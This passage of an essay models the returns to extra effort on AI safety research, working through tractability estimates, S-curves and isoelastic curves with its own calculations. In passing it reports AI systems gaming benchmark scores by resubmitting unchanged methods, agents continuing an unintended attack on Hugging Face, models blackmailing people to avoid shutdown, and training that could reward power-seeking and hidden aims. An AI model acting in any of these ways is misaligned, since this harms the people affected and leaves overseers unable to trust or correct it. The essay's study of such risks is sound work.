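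Some human work also keeps its value when AI labour is abundant. If a person builds a better test that makes all later automated research 1% more effective, the gain is the same as from adding 1% to total effort. Under logarithmic returns, a 1% increase is worth as much in a field a thousand times larger than today's as it is now.

The thousandfold fall assumes that AI researchers can replace people at every step. Suppose instead that every useful result needs an hour of human judgement and nine hours of other work. Without AI, 1,000 hours of human labour produce 100 results. If AI does the other nine hours, the same 1,000 hours produce 1,000 results. That is 3.3 doublings, and more AI labour can't increase the number further. An extra human hour now produces ten times as many results, but each is worth a tenth as much under logarithmic returns, so the value of the hour is unchanged (own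 calculation). For such a problem, R should be measured in hours of human judgement.

Judgement is a plausible bottleneck. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that alignment research includes many important tasks whose results are hard to check. Even if no AI system were trying to sabotage the work, automated research on these tasks could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, leaving developers wrongly confident that a new system is safe. If many copies of one model share a blind spot, running more of them adds hours to R without making the missing insight more likely to be found.

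Chen and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by choosing faults that already had benchmarks. Even there, the automated researchers tended to converge, with 98% of their methods for sycophancy and 95% for power-seeking using the same basic approach, though their scores kept improving. A monitoring system also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance.

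Experiments can be a bottleneck too. The automated researchers could try so many methods because each took only half an hour to train. Chen and colleagues expect that some harder faults will appear only when AI systems work on a task for days. If each trial took three days, five researchers each running one trial at a time would need 90 days to run 150 trials (own calculation). Adding researchers would help only if there were enough computing power to run their experiments at the same time. Even unlimited computing power would not shorten the wait if each experiment depended on the result of the last.

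## How much can tractability differ between problems?

Nobody has measured k, but Thomas Kwa argued in a 2022 post that it should rarely differ by more than a factor of 100 between the problems people seriously consider. The EA Forum's *Tractability* page recommends the post. If he is right, k may be less uncertain than the amount of AI safety effort, since counts of that effort can differ by a factor of 100 or more.

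### What a thousandfold increase would achieve

Kwa's baseline is a problem with a k of 10%. If a problem were ten times more tractable, a single doubling of resources would solve practically all of it. Kwa thinks people rarely find problems of reasonable scale and neglectedness that are more tractable than that.

If a problem were a tenth as tractable as the baseline, k would be 1%. Solving an expected 10% of it would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources. Kwa believes most problems that are solvable in theory are easier than that. He thinks that with 1,000 times the resources, humanity would have a far better than 10% chance of starting a Mars colony or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers.

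The upper limit follows almost by definition, because no doubling of resources can solve more than the whole problem. The lower limit is a judgement about what a thousandfold increase in resources would achieve. Under logarithmic returns, dividing that estimate by ten gives k, because a thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. For example, a 50% chance of success with 1,000 times the resources implies a k of 5% (own calculation).

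Kwa wrote the post in response to an argument he sometimes heard. For example, Amy says that cause A is 300 times larger in scale than cause B. Bernard agrees, but says that A might be 100 times less tractable, so B should get a third as much money as A. Such gaps in scale do occur. Kwa contrasts an estimate of 0.1% for the existential risk from nuclear war over the next century with the roughly 30% that many alignment researchers gave for advanced AI.

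Bernard's division is correct under logarithmic returns, where each problem should get a share of the budget proportional to its scale times k. But if B's k is the baseline 10%, A's must be 0.1%. Solving a tenth of A would then take 100 doublings of resources, or about 10^30 times as much (own calculation). Kwa concludes that Bernard must believe B is unusually tractable, that returns are far from logarithmic, or that nobody has a feasible plan for A. If A were only ten times less tractable than B, B should get a thirtieth as much as A.

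### Where the range does not apply

Kwa's first exception is problems with roughly linear returns, such as clearing a heap of rubbish from a backyard. For these problems, k rises with spending, so a single value of k is of little use, and Kwa recommends directly estimating the share of the problem solved per dollar. One reader objected that even this example has diminishing returns, because only so many trucks fit in a backyard.

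Problems that may be impossible to solve in principle are another exception. For example, the laws of physics might forbid teleportation, in which case no amount of funding would achieve it.

A problem can also be solvable in principle when nobody knows how to start working on it. The mathematician Richard Hamming recalled that success with time travel, teleportation or antigravity would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize, but nobody at Bell Labs worked on them because they had no way to begin. Kwa points out that even if physics allows teleportation, a researcher might have to study some other part of physics and hope that it led to a useful new theory.

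More generally, knowledge of a problem's structure overrides the logarithmic assumption. A reader gave the example of a COVID-19 vaccine. At the start of the pandemic, increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million had no appreciable chance of getting vaccines to billions of people, while increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion did.

### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

One reader asked whether Kwa had assumed his conclusion. Kwa replied that he had assumed each problem's tractability doesn't change much as that problem becomes less neglected, while his conclusion was about how much tractability differs between problems.

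That reply leaves a gap, because k could be constant at 10% for one problem and at 0.001% for another. Another reader made this point with two problems of equal scale and equal value per extra dollar, one of which receives 1,000 times less money. Their tractability must then differ a thousandfold. (The reader wrote that the neglected problem would be more tractable, but the formula makes it less tractable.)

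Kwa answered with the threshold model and a roughly log-uniform prior. This fills the gap, because k then depends only on the width of the range of possible difficulties. If people know the difficulty to within a factor of ten, k is 30%. If their range covers ten orders of magnitude, k is 3% (own calculation). Few people would claim a range much narrower than the first or much wider than the second, so for solvable problems the model implies an even narrower range of tractability than Kwa's. The model does not cover problems that may have no solution.

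Problems may also seem similarly tractable partly because of how people define them. A reader noticed that nobody describes global undernourishment as a problem that is more than 90% solved, although fewer than 10% of people are undernourished. People tend to define a problem so that most of it remains unsolved. Suppose doubling the resources would reduce undernourishment from 10% of people to 9%. That would solve a tenth of the problem if it covers only people who are undernourished now, but a hundredth if it covers everyone. The work is equally valuable either way, because the second problem is ten times as large (own calculation).

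Kwa's range can mislead someone who widens a problem and then uses the range to estimate k. Suppose the wider problem adds goals that are 1,000 times as important as the original ones but that nobody today can affect. The true k then falls about a thousandfold. An estimator who believes that k can't vary by more than a factor of 100 will lower it at most a hundredfold, and so will overvalue extra work at least tenfold (own calculation). "Making the long-term future with advanced AI go well" is a problem of this kind.

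The sample of problems may be misleading too. One reader suspected that global health programmes fall within a hundredfold range because evaluators only consider those with evidence of success. The same reader thought that attempts to influence the very long-term course of human culture might differ by a factor of a million or more. Another looked for organisations working on adaptation to extreme heat and found none to fund. In such cases, neglect is a sign that extra money would achieve little for now.

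### Is long failure a sign of a low k?

In the reply most relevant to AI safety, a reader argued that years of unsuccessful work are evidence that a problem is difficult. The reader estimated that 20 alignment researchers working 20 hours a week for five years would have put in 100,000 hours, and pointed out that the field still had no consensus on a solution.

Kwa compared this to a high-school student who has spent 100 hours on a problem of unknown difficulty without solving it. He thought the student's chance of solving it in the next 100 hours was probably above 1%, since there might be some trick, and that it would take strong evidence of difficulty to put the chance below 3%. The reader disagreed, arguing that a student who had no hints and couldn't learn new material would probably have tried everything they knew by then.

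Kwa said he kept changing his mind, but eventually accepted that the chance could easily be under 1% for some kinds of problem. He thought the chance depended on whether the student could learn new material. An academic field working on alignment seemed to him less likely to get stuck than one student with a fixed set of tools.

### What would make 1% coherent for AI safety?

80,000 Hours chose 1% for AI risk, apparently as a judgement call. That figure is at the bottom of Kwa's range, and the threshold model is one way to check whether the figure makes sense.

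A log-uniform prior with k at 1% is not a plausible description of anyone's uncertainty about AI safety, because it must cover 100 doublings of cost, or 30 orders of magnitude. If the cheapest plausible solution cost $1 million, the most expensive would cost about $10^36, roughly 10^22 years of the world's current economic output (own calculation).

The figure becomes coherent if extra effort can prevent only some of the possible catastrophes. Suppose the effort needed to prevent these lies somewhere between today's level and 100,000 times as much. That range has 16.6 doublings, so each doubling would remove 6% of the preventable part of the risk. For k to be 1% overall, the preventable part must be about 17% of the total risk. If the total risk is 10%, then 100,000 times the effort would still leave a risk of 8.3%.

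The next table repeats this calculation for other ranges (own calculation).

| Range of difficulty | k if effort could prevent all of the risk | Preventable share if k is 1% | Preventable share if k is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 orders of magnitude | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 5 orders of magnitude | 6% | 17% | 83% |
| 10 orders of magnitude | 3% | 33% | Not possible |
| 30 orders of magnitude | 1% | 100% | Not possible |

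The rest of the risk might come from AI systems that nobody can align in time, from developers who ignore a known solution, or from harms unrelated to alignment. The chance that AI turns out safe without extra effort isn't part of the risk, so someone who expects alignment to be easy by default should lower their estimate of the problem's scale, not of k.

A low k can also reflect a link between danger and difficulty. The essay *beware point estimates of problem difficulty* illustrates this with a box that contains one of two puzzles, chosen by a coin toss. One pays $1,000 but is almost impossible, and the other pays $1 and is trivial. Multiplying the average prize of about $500 by the average chance of success of about a half suggests that an attempt is worth about $250, but it is actually worth less than $1.

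AI risk could have the same structure. Suppose there is an even chance that the risk is 1% and k is 10%, and an even chance that the risk is 19% and k is 0.1%. Multiplying the average risk by the average k implies that a doubling would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points. The correct average is 0.06 points, which is what a k of 0.6% would give at a risk of 10% (own calculation).

### Does alignment have a plan of attack?

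The case for a very low k is strongest if nobody knows how to approach the hard part of alignment. When Kwa's post appeared, a reader noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has worked on alignment for many years, saw no promising way to approach the core of the problem. MIRI now wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved alignment, according to a 2026 statement quoted in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) similarly describes alignment as a nascent field that has made little progress.

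Großmann goes further and argues that alignment has no general solution. Human values conflict and change, so developers have no single fixed target. Even with a fixed target, no general procedure can certify that a sufficiently complex system will meet it in every situation. He cites proofs that such verification is computationally intractable for some types of system and impossible for others.

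If "the problem" is to get a guarantee, it falls under Kwa's exception for problems that are impossible in principle. But k for AI risk measures how far the risk falls, and risk can fall without a guarantee. Großmann acknowledges that the proofs concern worst cases, that developers can achieve narrow objectives under restricted conditions, and that alignment remains an important way to control risk. His other argument has more bearing on k. He expects serious harm to come from the way many AI systems interact with people and institutions, even if each system is aligned. If he is right, technical alignment research can remove only part of the total risk.

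Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, takes the opposite view. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he writes that the problem increasingly looks solvable. His main evidence is an automated audit in which one AI model tries to get another to misbehave and a third judges the result. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved considerably between May and November 2025. One type of misbehaviour, which includes blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, fell to almost zero after Anthropic added some fairly simple training data.

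If staff numbers grow by 25% a year, six months of growth adds about a sixth of a doubling (own calculation). So much improvement from so little extra effort would suggest a k far above 1% if the audit measured the whole problem and the extra effort caused the improvement, but neither is likely. Leike calls the audit "very imperfect" and says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what current models do. Once models are too capable for that, many current methods won't work in the same way. Anthropic also spent much of 2025 on methods for supervising tasks whose results are hard to judge, and made little progress.

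Another reason for caution is a later incident, the 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and, Großmann reports, called it a misalignment incident in which agents recognised that the attack was unintended but carried on. These were not Anthropic's models, so the incident doesn't contradict Leike's audit results, but it does show that progress on known tests can coexist with serious failures elsewhere.

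Leike does have a plan of attack, which is to build an AI system that is as good as people at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it, and then use it to solve the harder problem. He argues that people could still check its work because alignment research is their own field. Besides warning about hidden errors, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* raises another difficulty for this plan, which is that researchers can't directly measure whether a sufficiently advanced AI is aligned. They have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how relevant the results are.

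Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, is between these positions. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), he uses his colleague Chris Olah's scale of difficulty, which runs from trivial through the steam engine and the Apollo programme to P versus NP, an unsolved problem in computer science. Hubinger considers most current models fairly well aligned, but he has seen little evidence that rules out alignment being as hard as the Apollo programme. He is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP, though he thinks it could be close.

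His reason is that the most worrying causes of misalignment have barely arisen yet. In early 2024 he put a 20–25% chance on catastrophic problems from training AI systems to pursue long-term goals in the real world, such as running a company, because this could reward them for seeking power and hiding their aims. Developers had done little training of that kind by late 2025, so the good behaviour of current models is weak evidence about this danger. But he also lists specific research that could help, including inspecting a model's internal reasoning and experimenting on models that researchers deliberately make misaligned, whereas nobody knows what to try first for teleportation.

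Optimism about alignment doesn't always support a higher k. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. That lowers the scale of the problem about sevenfold (own calculation) but doesn't settle the value of k. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he expected current methods to be enough. On his view, more speculative alignment research would achieve little, but for the opposite reason to MIRI's.

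Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says the risk is "very elastic to how much people try", according to Transformer. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) puts the risk of an AI takeover at 75% with almost no dedicated effort and 7% under its most ambitious plan, a 91% reduction. If the two plans differed in effort by a factor of 100,000, k would be about 5.5%. If k were 1%, they would have to be 91 doublings apart (own calculation).

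Greenblatt's best case also depends on political will and international coordination, so the effect of research spending alone should be smaller. If k is 1% and the range is five orders of magnitude, even the largest plausible amount of work would leave 83% of the risk. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 doesn't justify that much pessimism, because researchers have specific approaches to try, some of which have already worked on current models. It doesn't justify Greenblatt's optimism either, because nobody has tested those approaches on systems that people can't understand. If enough effort could prevent half of the risk, k would be about 3%.

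## When do returns rise with resources instead of falling?

A single value of k describes AI safety only if each doubling of resources achieves about as much as the last. Early doublings may achieve less than later ones, in which case k rises as resources grow. The value of an extra dollar may still fall, because each doubling costs twice as much as the one before. It rises only if each doubling achieves more than twice as much as the last (own calculation). Under square-root returns, for example, each doubling achieves 41% more than the previous one, so the value of an extra dollar still falls.

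In *Concave and convex altruism* (Moorhouse, 2022), a returns curve is concave where an extra dollar buys less than the one before and convex where it buys more. Moorhouse presumes that no real curve is convex forever, but he thinks many are S-shaped. For example, a mining company that finds gold deep underground must first dig, then collects the gold that is easy to reach, and finally works hard for what is left.

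Cotton-Barratt calls the logarithmic model "essentially an ignorance prior", a default for people who know little about a problem's structure. Sometimes people do know something about that structure, such as that the first dollars will achieve almost nothing.

### Start-up costs

In *A cause can be too neglected*, Saulius Šimčikas describes coming across the welfare problems of baitfish, farmed fish released for anglers, and rodents fed to pet snakes. Almost nobody seemed to be working on these problems, which he first saw as an advantage and later as a disadvantage too. Whoever starts on a new cause has to build up knowledge from nothing, hire beginners who have no mentors, and interest donors in a problem they have never heard of. By contrast, someone who wants to support a suicide hotline can fund an organisation that already runs one.

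Suppose a cause makes no progress until it has received $1 million, and each doubling after that solves 10% of the problem. A donor who splits $4 million equally between four such causes achieves nothing, while one who gives it all to a single cause solves 20% of that problem. Average progress per dollar is highest when total spending is about 2.7 times the start-up cost, whatever the value of k (own calculation). One reader of the essay therefore suggested judging neglectedness against the size of the planned investment. A small donor and a large one could then correctly reach different conclusions about the same cause.

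Šimčikas considers this a minor argument against new causes, because early work on a cause also shows how promising it is. Existing fields can also supply some of what a new cause needs to get started. For example, animal advocates already know how to lobby legislators, although their experience campaigning against consumer brands would be of little use against baitfish suppliers.

AI risk research is no longer at the early stage where extra resources achieve little. Another reader placed it there because nobody was building anything like dangerous AI and papers only informed more papers. Researchers can now study harmful behaviour in real systems, and the field has more than 1,000 staff, with established employers and funders. The work of getting started now matters mainly for new branches of the field.

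### A known minimum cost

Cotton-Barratt uses the COVID-19 vaccine as an example of a problem whose structure people could see in advance. When the disease emerged, the problem was as neglected as it could be, but increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million achieved almost nothing, because neither sum could pay for distributing doses to billions of people.

The first $1 million may still have been valuable, because its effect depends on everyone's total spending by the deadline. A minimum cost makes extra money more valuable if others are sure to cover it. In the earlier problem, the routine work costs $1 billion and the uncertain part costs between $1 million and $1 trillion. If total spending stops at $500 million, an extra $1 million achieves nothing. If it reaches $2 billion, an extra $1 million adds 0.007 percentage points to the chance of success, twice as much as it would without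 the routine work (own calculation).

Early work can also attract later spending, which Cotton-Barratt thinks may restore something like logarithmic returns in expectation. He didn't think this applied to the vaccine, because later spending would obviously far exceed $2 million whatever the early work did.

The example depends on people knowing roughly where the minimum lies. In a reply to Moorhouse, Carl Shulman pointed out that when the cost of a convex project is uncertain, the expected returns to funding it diminish again. If the minimum could be anything from $1 million to $1 billion, with every doubling equally likely to contain it, the two-millionth dollar is 100 times as likely to reach it as the 200-millionth (own calculation). Anyone could estimate the price of billions of vaccine doses, but there is no comparable estimate for making advanced AI safe.

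### Parts that are useful only together

*Against neglectedness* calls problems "clustered value problems" if work on them brings little or no benefit until they are completely solved. Its examples include developing vaccines, eliminating an infectious disease, and building safe AI, if any deviation from a perfect design could still be disastrous. The essay argues that diminishing returns are largely irrelevant to these problems. People may do the easy parts first, but someone has to do the hard parts too, so every hour contributes equally to the result.

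That reasoning works for a project of known size that others will finish. If nobody knows the size, returns also depend on the number of parts. Suppose each part has its own log-uniform difficulty and receives an equal share of the money. With two parts, the value of an extra dollar rises until total spending reaches 2.7 times the lowest plausible cost of the whole solution. With five parts, it rises until spending reaches 55 times that cost. Beyond those points, the value of an extra dollar falls, although k keeps rising to the end of the range (own calculation).

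AI safety plausibly has this structure, because a reliable alignment method doesn't help if developers ignore it. If researchers have an 80% chance of finding a method in time, and developers have a 10% chance of adopting it, the overall chance of success is 8%. Raising the chance of adoption by ten percentage points would double that to 16%, while raising the chance of finding a method by the same amount would increase it only to 9% (own calculation). Work on the weaker part can therefore be very valuable even when the field looks crowded.

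### How far do the examples carry over?

Most of Moorhouse's examples are single projects. A photographer has to set up the equipment before taking one picture, a car maker becomes more efficient by moving from a garage to a factory, and a zoo has no use for half a lion. A donor funding such projects should concentrate money on a few and coordinate with other donors. If ten donors can each afford a tenth of a project, they all need to choose the same one.

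Moorhouse suggests comparing such projects by their average return, which is the share of the problem a project would solve if it succeeded, multiplied by its chance of success and divided by the cost of a serious attempt. A $50 million project with a 20% chance of solving 5% of AI risk would solve 1% in expectation. If the field receives $100 million a year and k is 1%, an ordinary $50 million increase would solve 0.58% (own calculation). A funder could therefore prefer the project without believing that returns rise across the whole field. He doesn't think the overall curve for effective altruism is convex.

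Donny Feng claims more broadly that returns in most real situations follow an S-curve, with a lag phase, a growth phase and a mature phase. Feng attributes this to network effects, large upfront investments and learning from experience. The main example is solar power. Investors put a record $386 billion into renewable energy in the first half of 2025, most of it into solar, but solar still supplies only about 7% of the world's electricity. Feng argues that solar is at the start of its growth phase, and that a donor who relied on neglectedness would wrongly turn to less crowded technologies such as geothermal energy.

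Learning can slow the fall in returns. Suppose each doubling of production cuts the cost of solar panels by 20%. As production grows, an extra panel contributes less to the next doubling, but the saving applies to more future panels. If future sales grow in line with past production, these two effects cancel. Each extra panel still saves less as panels get cheaper, but a dollar buys more of them, so the returns from learning per dollar stay about constant rather than rising (own calculation). Feng's other example, alternatives to meat, is weaker because the growth phase is still a prediction.

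Safety standards may be the closest parallel in AI. Feng lists AI safety laws among the things that work better as more people or institutions adopt them. A rule that covers nine of ten leading developers may achieve little if the tenth can cause a catastrophe alone. Research doesn't need wide adoption in the same way, since a useful published result can help every developer.

### An S-curve for success on AI

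Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed a different S-curve in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017). The essay is a dialogue about a company that plans to build trading drones without taking security seriously. One character hopes that good advice could raise the chance of a secure system from 0% to 10%. The other answers that effort shifts the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rather than adding a fixed number of percentage points. If the odds are a million to one against, advice that improves them fivefold leaves them at 200,000 to one, and the chance of success still rounds to 0.0%. A project that starts with a 15% chance might reach 30% or even 80%.

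Yudkowsky has since applied the same curve to humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI, which he places near the bottom of the curve. He doesn't specify how much doubling resources would shift the odds. The table assumes it would double them (own calculation).

| Chance of success now | Gain from doubling effort | Share of the remaining risk removed | Value of an extra dollar, compared with the first |
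|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 points | 1% | 98% |
| 10% | 8.2 points | 9% | 81% |
| 50% | 16.7 points | 33% | 25% |
| 90% | 4.7 points | 47% | 1% |
| 99% | 0.5 points | 50% | 0.01% |

If p is the present chance of success, the third column is

share of the remaining risk removed = p / (1 + p).

This share is k when "the problem" means the risk that remains. A pessimist who gives success a 1% chance should therefore put k at about 1%, and an optimist who gives it a 99% chance should put k at about 50%. They may agree about how research changes the odds and disagree about k only because they start from different chances of success. Both expect a doubling to raise the chance of success only slightly in percentage points, while someone who puts that chance near 50% expects a much larger rise.

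However, the curve does not explain 80,000 Hours' combination of a 10% risk with a k of 1%. A 10% risk is a 90% chance of success, for which the table gives a k of 47%. For k to be 1% at that point, each doubling would have to improve the odds by only about 1.1% (own calculation).

Uncertainty about where we are on the curve can reconcile the figures. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI will be safe whatever anyone does, and a 10% chance that the problem is so hard that success has only a 1% chance. The total risk is then 9.9%. Doubling the effort helps only in the hard case and cuts the total risk by about 0.1 percentage points, so k is 1% (own calculation). Two people can agree that the risk is 10% and still differ almost fiftyfold on k if one thinks the problem is moderately hard and the other thinks it is either trivial or nearly hopeless.

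The last column shows that returns per dollar do not rise along this S-curve. While success is unlikely, returns are close to linear, so a pessimist has little reason to think that an extra dollar is worth much less after the field grows tenfold. As success becomes more likely, the value of an extra dollar falls steeply. The curve is S-shaped only when the horizontal axis is marked in doublings.

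An extra dollar becomes more valuable as spending grows only if the odds of success rise more than proportionally with effort. If each doubling of effort quadrupled the odds, the value of an extra dollar would rise until the chance of success reached 25%. But that curve would mean being 82% sure of the problem's difficulty to within a factor of ten. The curve in the table implies 52%, which is still above the 30% limit in Cotton-Barratt's test for deep uncertainty. A curve of this kind that just passes the test raises the odds by about 45% per doubling, and k never exceeds 9% of the whole problem (own calculation). This curve therefore gives people who are deeply uncertain about the difficulty of alignment no grounds to expect rising returns per dollar.

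Success may not follow this exact curve, either. In *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2020), Howes looked for a natural scale on which to compare reductions in extinction risk. He notes that log odds usefully stretch out probabilities near 0 and 1, but that other transformations do too, and that statisticians favour log odds mostly for mathematical convenience. The figures at the ends of the table depend most on which transformation is used.

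Money may also be a poor measure of effort. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, a secure system needs a founder with a rare way of thinking, and investors who lack it can't recognise it in others. One reader asked why the company couldn't offer $10 million for each security flaw anyone could demonstrate. Another answered that companies often refuse to pay for flaws the person in charge doesn't take seriously. If Yudkowsky is right about alignment, doubling the budget could barely change the odds of success.

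### Is neglectedness still a useful guide?

If returns sometimes rise, low spending is weaker evidence that extra money would do a lot of good. *Against neglectedness* criticizes 80,000 Hours for treating the US government's roughly $8 billion a year of spending on climate change as an argument against working on it. It argues that entrepreneurs don't avoid an industry because it has just received a lot of money. It also questions whether the people already in a field have taken the best opportunities. Of 76 animal charities in the UK, only four appeared to focus on factory farming, so a newcomer to this crowded field could still find important work that almost nobody was doing.

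Several readers defended neglectedness, arguing that in a crowded field someone else is more likely to do the same work anyway. Even if people choose projects at random, they gradually take the best ones by chance, so returns still diminish for anyone who chooses well.

80,000 Hours pointed out in a reply that its framework already allows for personal fit, which can make a hundredfold difference between causes. It also suggested measuring effective resources as the square root of funding multiplied by the square root of talent. An increase in funding alone would then let each extra person add more to effective resources. Under logarithmic returns, however, the person's effect on the problem wouldn't change, because quadrupling the funding doubles both what an extra person adds and the total (own calculation). On this model, the effect of choosing a career in a field therefore depends on how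 many people work in it, regardless of its funding.

*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite assumption, that other funders choose well. If they share a donor's values and know what the donor knows, they will move money until an extra dollar does equal good in every cause they support. The donor then can't tell from the level of spending where the next dollar should go, and a cause with no funding is probably a poor one. If an extra dollar does equal good in a cause with $100 million and one with $10 million, scale times k must be ten times as large for the first (own calculation).

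The essay also questions whether diminishing returns are normal for charities. A company with rising returns can expand, cut its prices and take customers from competitors until its returns stop rising. A charity in the same position would have to persuade donors that its work becomes cheaper as it grows, and many donors wouldn't notice. One reader replied with evidence of diminishing returns in research, lobbying and election campaigns. The response was that the research figures measured percentage growth, and that the political studies had not compared the effect of a campaign's second dollar with that of its first.

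80,000 Hours accepts part of this criticism. It considers neglectedness a good sign only when others neglect a problem for bad reasons, such as not valuing the people it affects. Most funders give little weight to future generations, so 80,000 Hours does not see low spending on extinction risks as good evidence that the work is unpromising.

Other critics prefer to estimate the value of the next dollar directly. They argue that anyone who can fill in the framework's three factors already has that estimate, and that an important decision needs a close look at what the money would buy. One direct estimate put the cost of a system to detect and deflect asteroids at $20 billion, or about $2.50 per life saved, without using a figure for what others spend on asteroids. A defender of the framework replied that the direct question is harder for AI safety. The defender would have had trouble saying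 what share of the problem another $100 would solve, but felt somewhat more able to guess the effect of doubling the field and to check that guess separately from the estimate of current spending.

A related criticism is that neglectedness is only a proxy for tractability. It may help someone scan thousands of possible causes, but people also use "that's not neglected" to dismiss good projects without examining them. US politics, for example, is a crowded field, yet newcomers funded by effective altruists have outperformed established organisations at polling and testing messages. The reply was that every neglected topic belongs to some larger crowded one, and that people find these topics by looking for neglect. Both sides can be right if funders use neglectedness to find possible projects and then assess each one directly before making a grant. For AI safety, this means checking what a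 particular team would do with the money, even if funding for the field is growing quickly.

In its main response to the possibility of rising returns, 80,000 Hours says that they might occur at very small scales within a problem, but that even there the first work provides valuable information. Suppose a donor with $50 million thinks a new cause has a 5% chance of being ten times as cost-effective as the best existing one, and is otherwise worthless. Spending $1 million to find out would solve none of the problem, but it would give the donor a 5% chance of moving the $50 million to something ten times better. In expectation, that chance is worth as much as giving an extra $22.5 million to the existing cause (own calculation, ignoring diminishing returns). The argument depends on having a donor who would actually move the money, so it is much weaker for a small group without a large funder.

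80,000 Hours also thinks that rising returns are more common within organisations than across whole problems. A new AI safety organisation might need ten people before it produces much, so its first few hires could look like poor value. But a field of 1,100 people could contain 110 organisations of that size, each at a different stage. Adding another would increase the field by less than 1% (own calculation), so the jump in that organisation's output would barely affect returns across the field.

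## How far do the results move under other curves?

Returns that diminish don't have to diminish logarithmically. As a field grows, the value of an extra dollar could fall more slowly than 1/R, or faster. One family of curves covers many of these possibilities:

marginal value = c × R^(−η),

where R is the resources going to the problem, c is a constant, and η (the Greek letter eta) measures the curvature. Returns are linear if η is 0 and logarithmic if η is 1. If η is 2, each doubling of resources cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter. Economists call these curves isoelastic, because a 1% rise in resources always lowers marginal value by about η percent.

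The square-root pattern that Wagner-Döbler found in the early growth of mathematics and physics corresponds to an η of 0.5. If each doubling solves a fixed share of the remaining problem, instead of the whole problem, η is slightly above 1. It is 1.01 when that share is 1% and 1.15 when it is 10% (own calculation). S-shaped curves fall outside the family because their curvature changes.

### Which values have funders and researchers used?

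In 2021, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) put η at 0.375 for the charities that GiveWell recommends. At that value, doubling the money reduces the good the next dollar does by 23%, compared with 50% under logarithmic returns. Open Philanthropy expected returns to research and advocacy to be closer to logarithmic. That work depends on finding the right people, whereas GiveWell's charities mostly deliver supplies, such as malaria drugs, which are easier to scale up.

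The 0.375 was an attempt at an empirical estimate, but the figure for research and advocacy was only a prior, or starting belief. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, Open Philanthropy cites Cotton-Barratt's model for its logarithmic default. The default is therefore not independent evidence for his argument.

The same essay links η to the supply of good projects. If a funder pays for the most cost-effective projects first, and the amount it can spend on projects above any given standard of cost-effectiveness follows a power law, then returns are isoelastic. Halving the standard multiplies that amount by 2^(1/η), which is 2 under logarithmic returns (η = 1), 4 if η is 0.5, and 6.3 if η is 0.375 (own calculation).

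A funder could therefore estimate η by comparing the total cost of the projects it would accept at two different standards. Lowering the standard from ten times to eight times the cost-effectiveness of cash transfers should let GiveWell spend 81% more if η is 0.375, but only 25% more if returns are logarithmic (own calculation). In 2021, GiveWell expected to find about $400 million of opportunities that met or exceeded the lower standard. Open Philanthropy thought this was very promising because GiveWell had only recently begun to look for projects at that level.

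The essay's first reason for assuming a power law is that it makes the mathematics easy. Cotton-Barratt commented that a power law might suit opportunities to fund research, since there could be a lot of mediocre research to pay for, but he still favoured a log-uniform distribution for the difficulty of breakthroughs. The essay's author replied that Cotton-Barratt's example of 100 equally valuable problems fits the power law with η = 1. The two views are therefore compatible. The ratio of mediocre to excellent projects is what matters, and a higher ratio means a lower η.

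Some people have argued for values above 1. One argument is that a donor's wealth tends to grow when other people's does, so a donor who can afford to give more is often giving to a field that has become more crowded. A researcher at Open Philanthropy, writing in a personal capacity, doubted that this matters much for global poverty over a few years. Much of what supports the rural poor comes from government budgets, foreign aid and subsistence farming, which don't follow the stock market from year to year.

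The researcher also argued that combining many small causes flattens the overall curve. Suppose the value of a dollar to a person is inversely proportional to that person's income. In a village where everyone has $100, giving each person another $100 halves the value of the next dollar. A second $100 each would reduce that new value by a third. But if a neighbouring village of the same size already has incomes of $200, the funder can spread the second round evenly across both villages, and the value of the next dollar falls by only a fifth (own calculation).

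For AI safety, Cook and Corlouer assumed that a year's research output rises with the 0.3 power of that year's spending, and influence over AI developers with the 0.2 power. In the notation used here, those are η values of 0.7 for research (90% range 0.4 to 0.9) and 0.8 for influence (90% range 0.5 to 0.9). These are rough guesses. Cook suggested that citations, or votes on posts on the Alignment Forum, a research website, could provide data for a better estimate.

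These values describe how much research and influence the money buys. Their model then uses an S-shaped curve to convert research and influence into a chance of success, which it discounts for delay and for other catastrophes that could come first. They reported how this discounted chance changes with the size of the initial fund, which they put at $4 billion.

| Initial fund, compared with $4 billion | Discounted chance of success | Points gained per doubling since the previous row (own calculation) |
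|---|---|---|
| 0.1 times | 9.2% | – |
| 0.5 times | 21.9% | 5.5 |
| 1 times | 31.7% | 9.8 |
| 1.5 times | 38.6% | 11.8 |
| 10 times | 66.8% | 10.3 |

From half the assumed fund to ten times as much, each doubling adds 10 to 12 percentage points, so the model as a whole is roughly logarithmic over that range, although none of its parts is. This shows that an η below 1 for research output is compatible with an η of about 1 for reducing risk. It doesn't confirm logarithmic returns, because the result follows from guesses about where the S-curve begins and how steep it is.

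### The same margin today, very different totals

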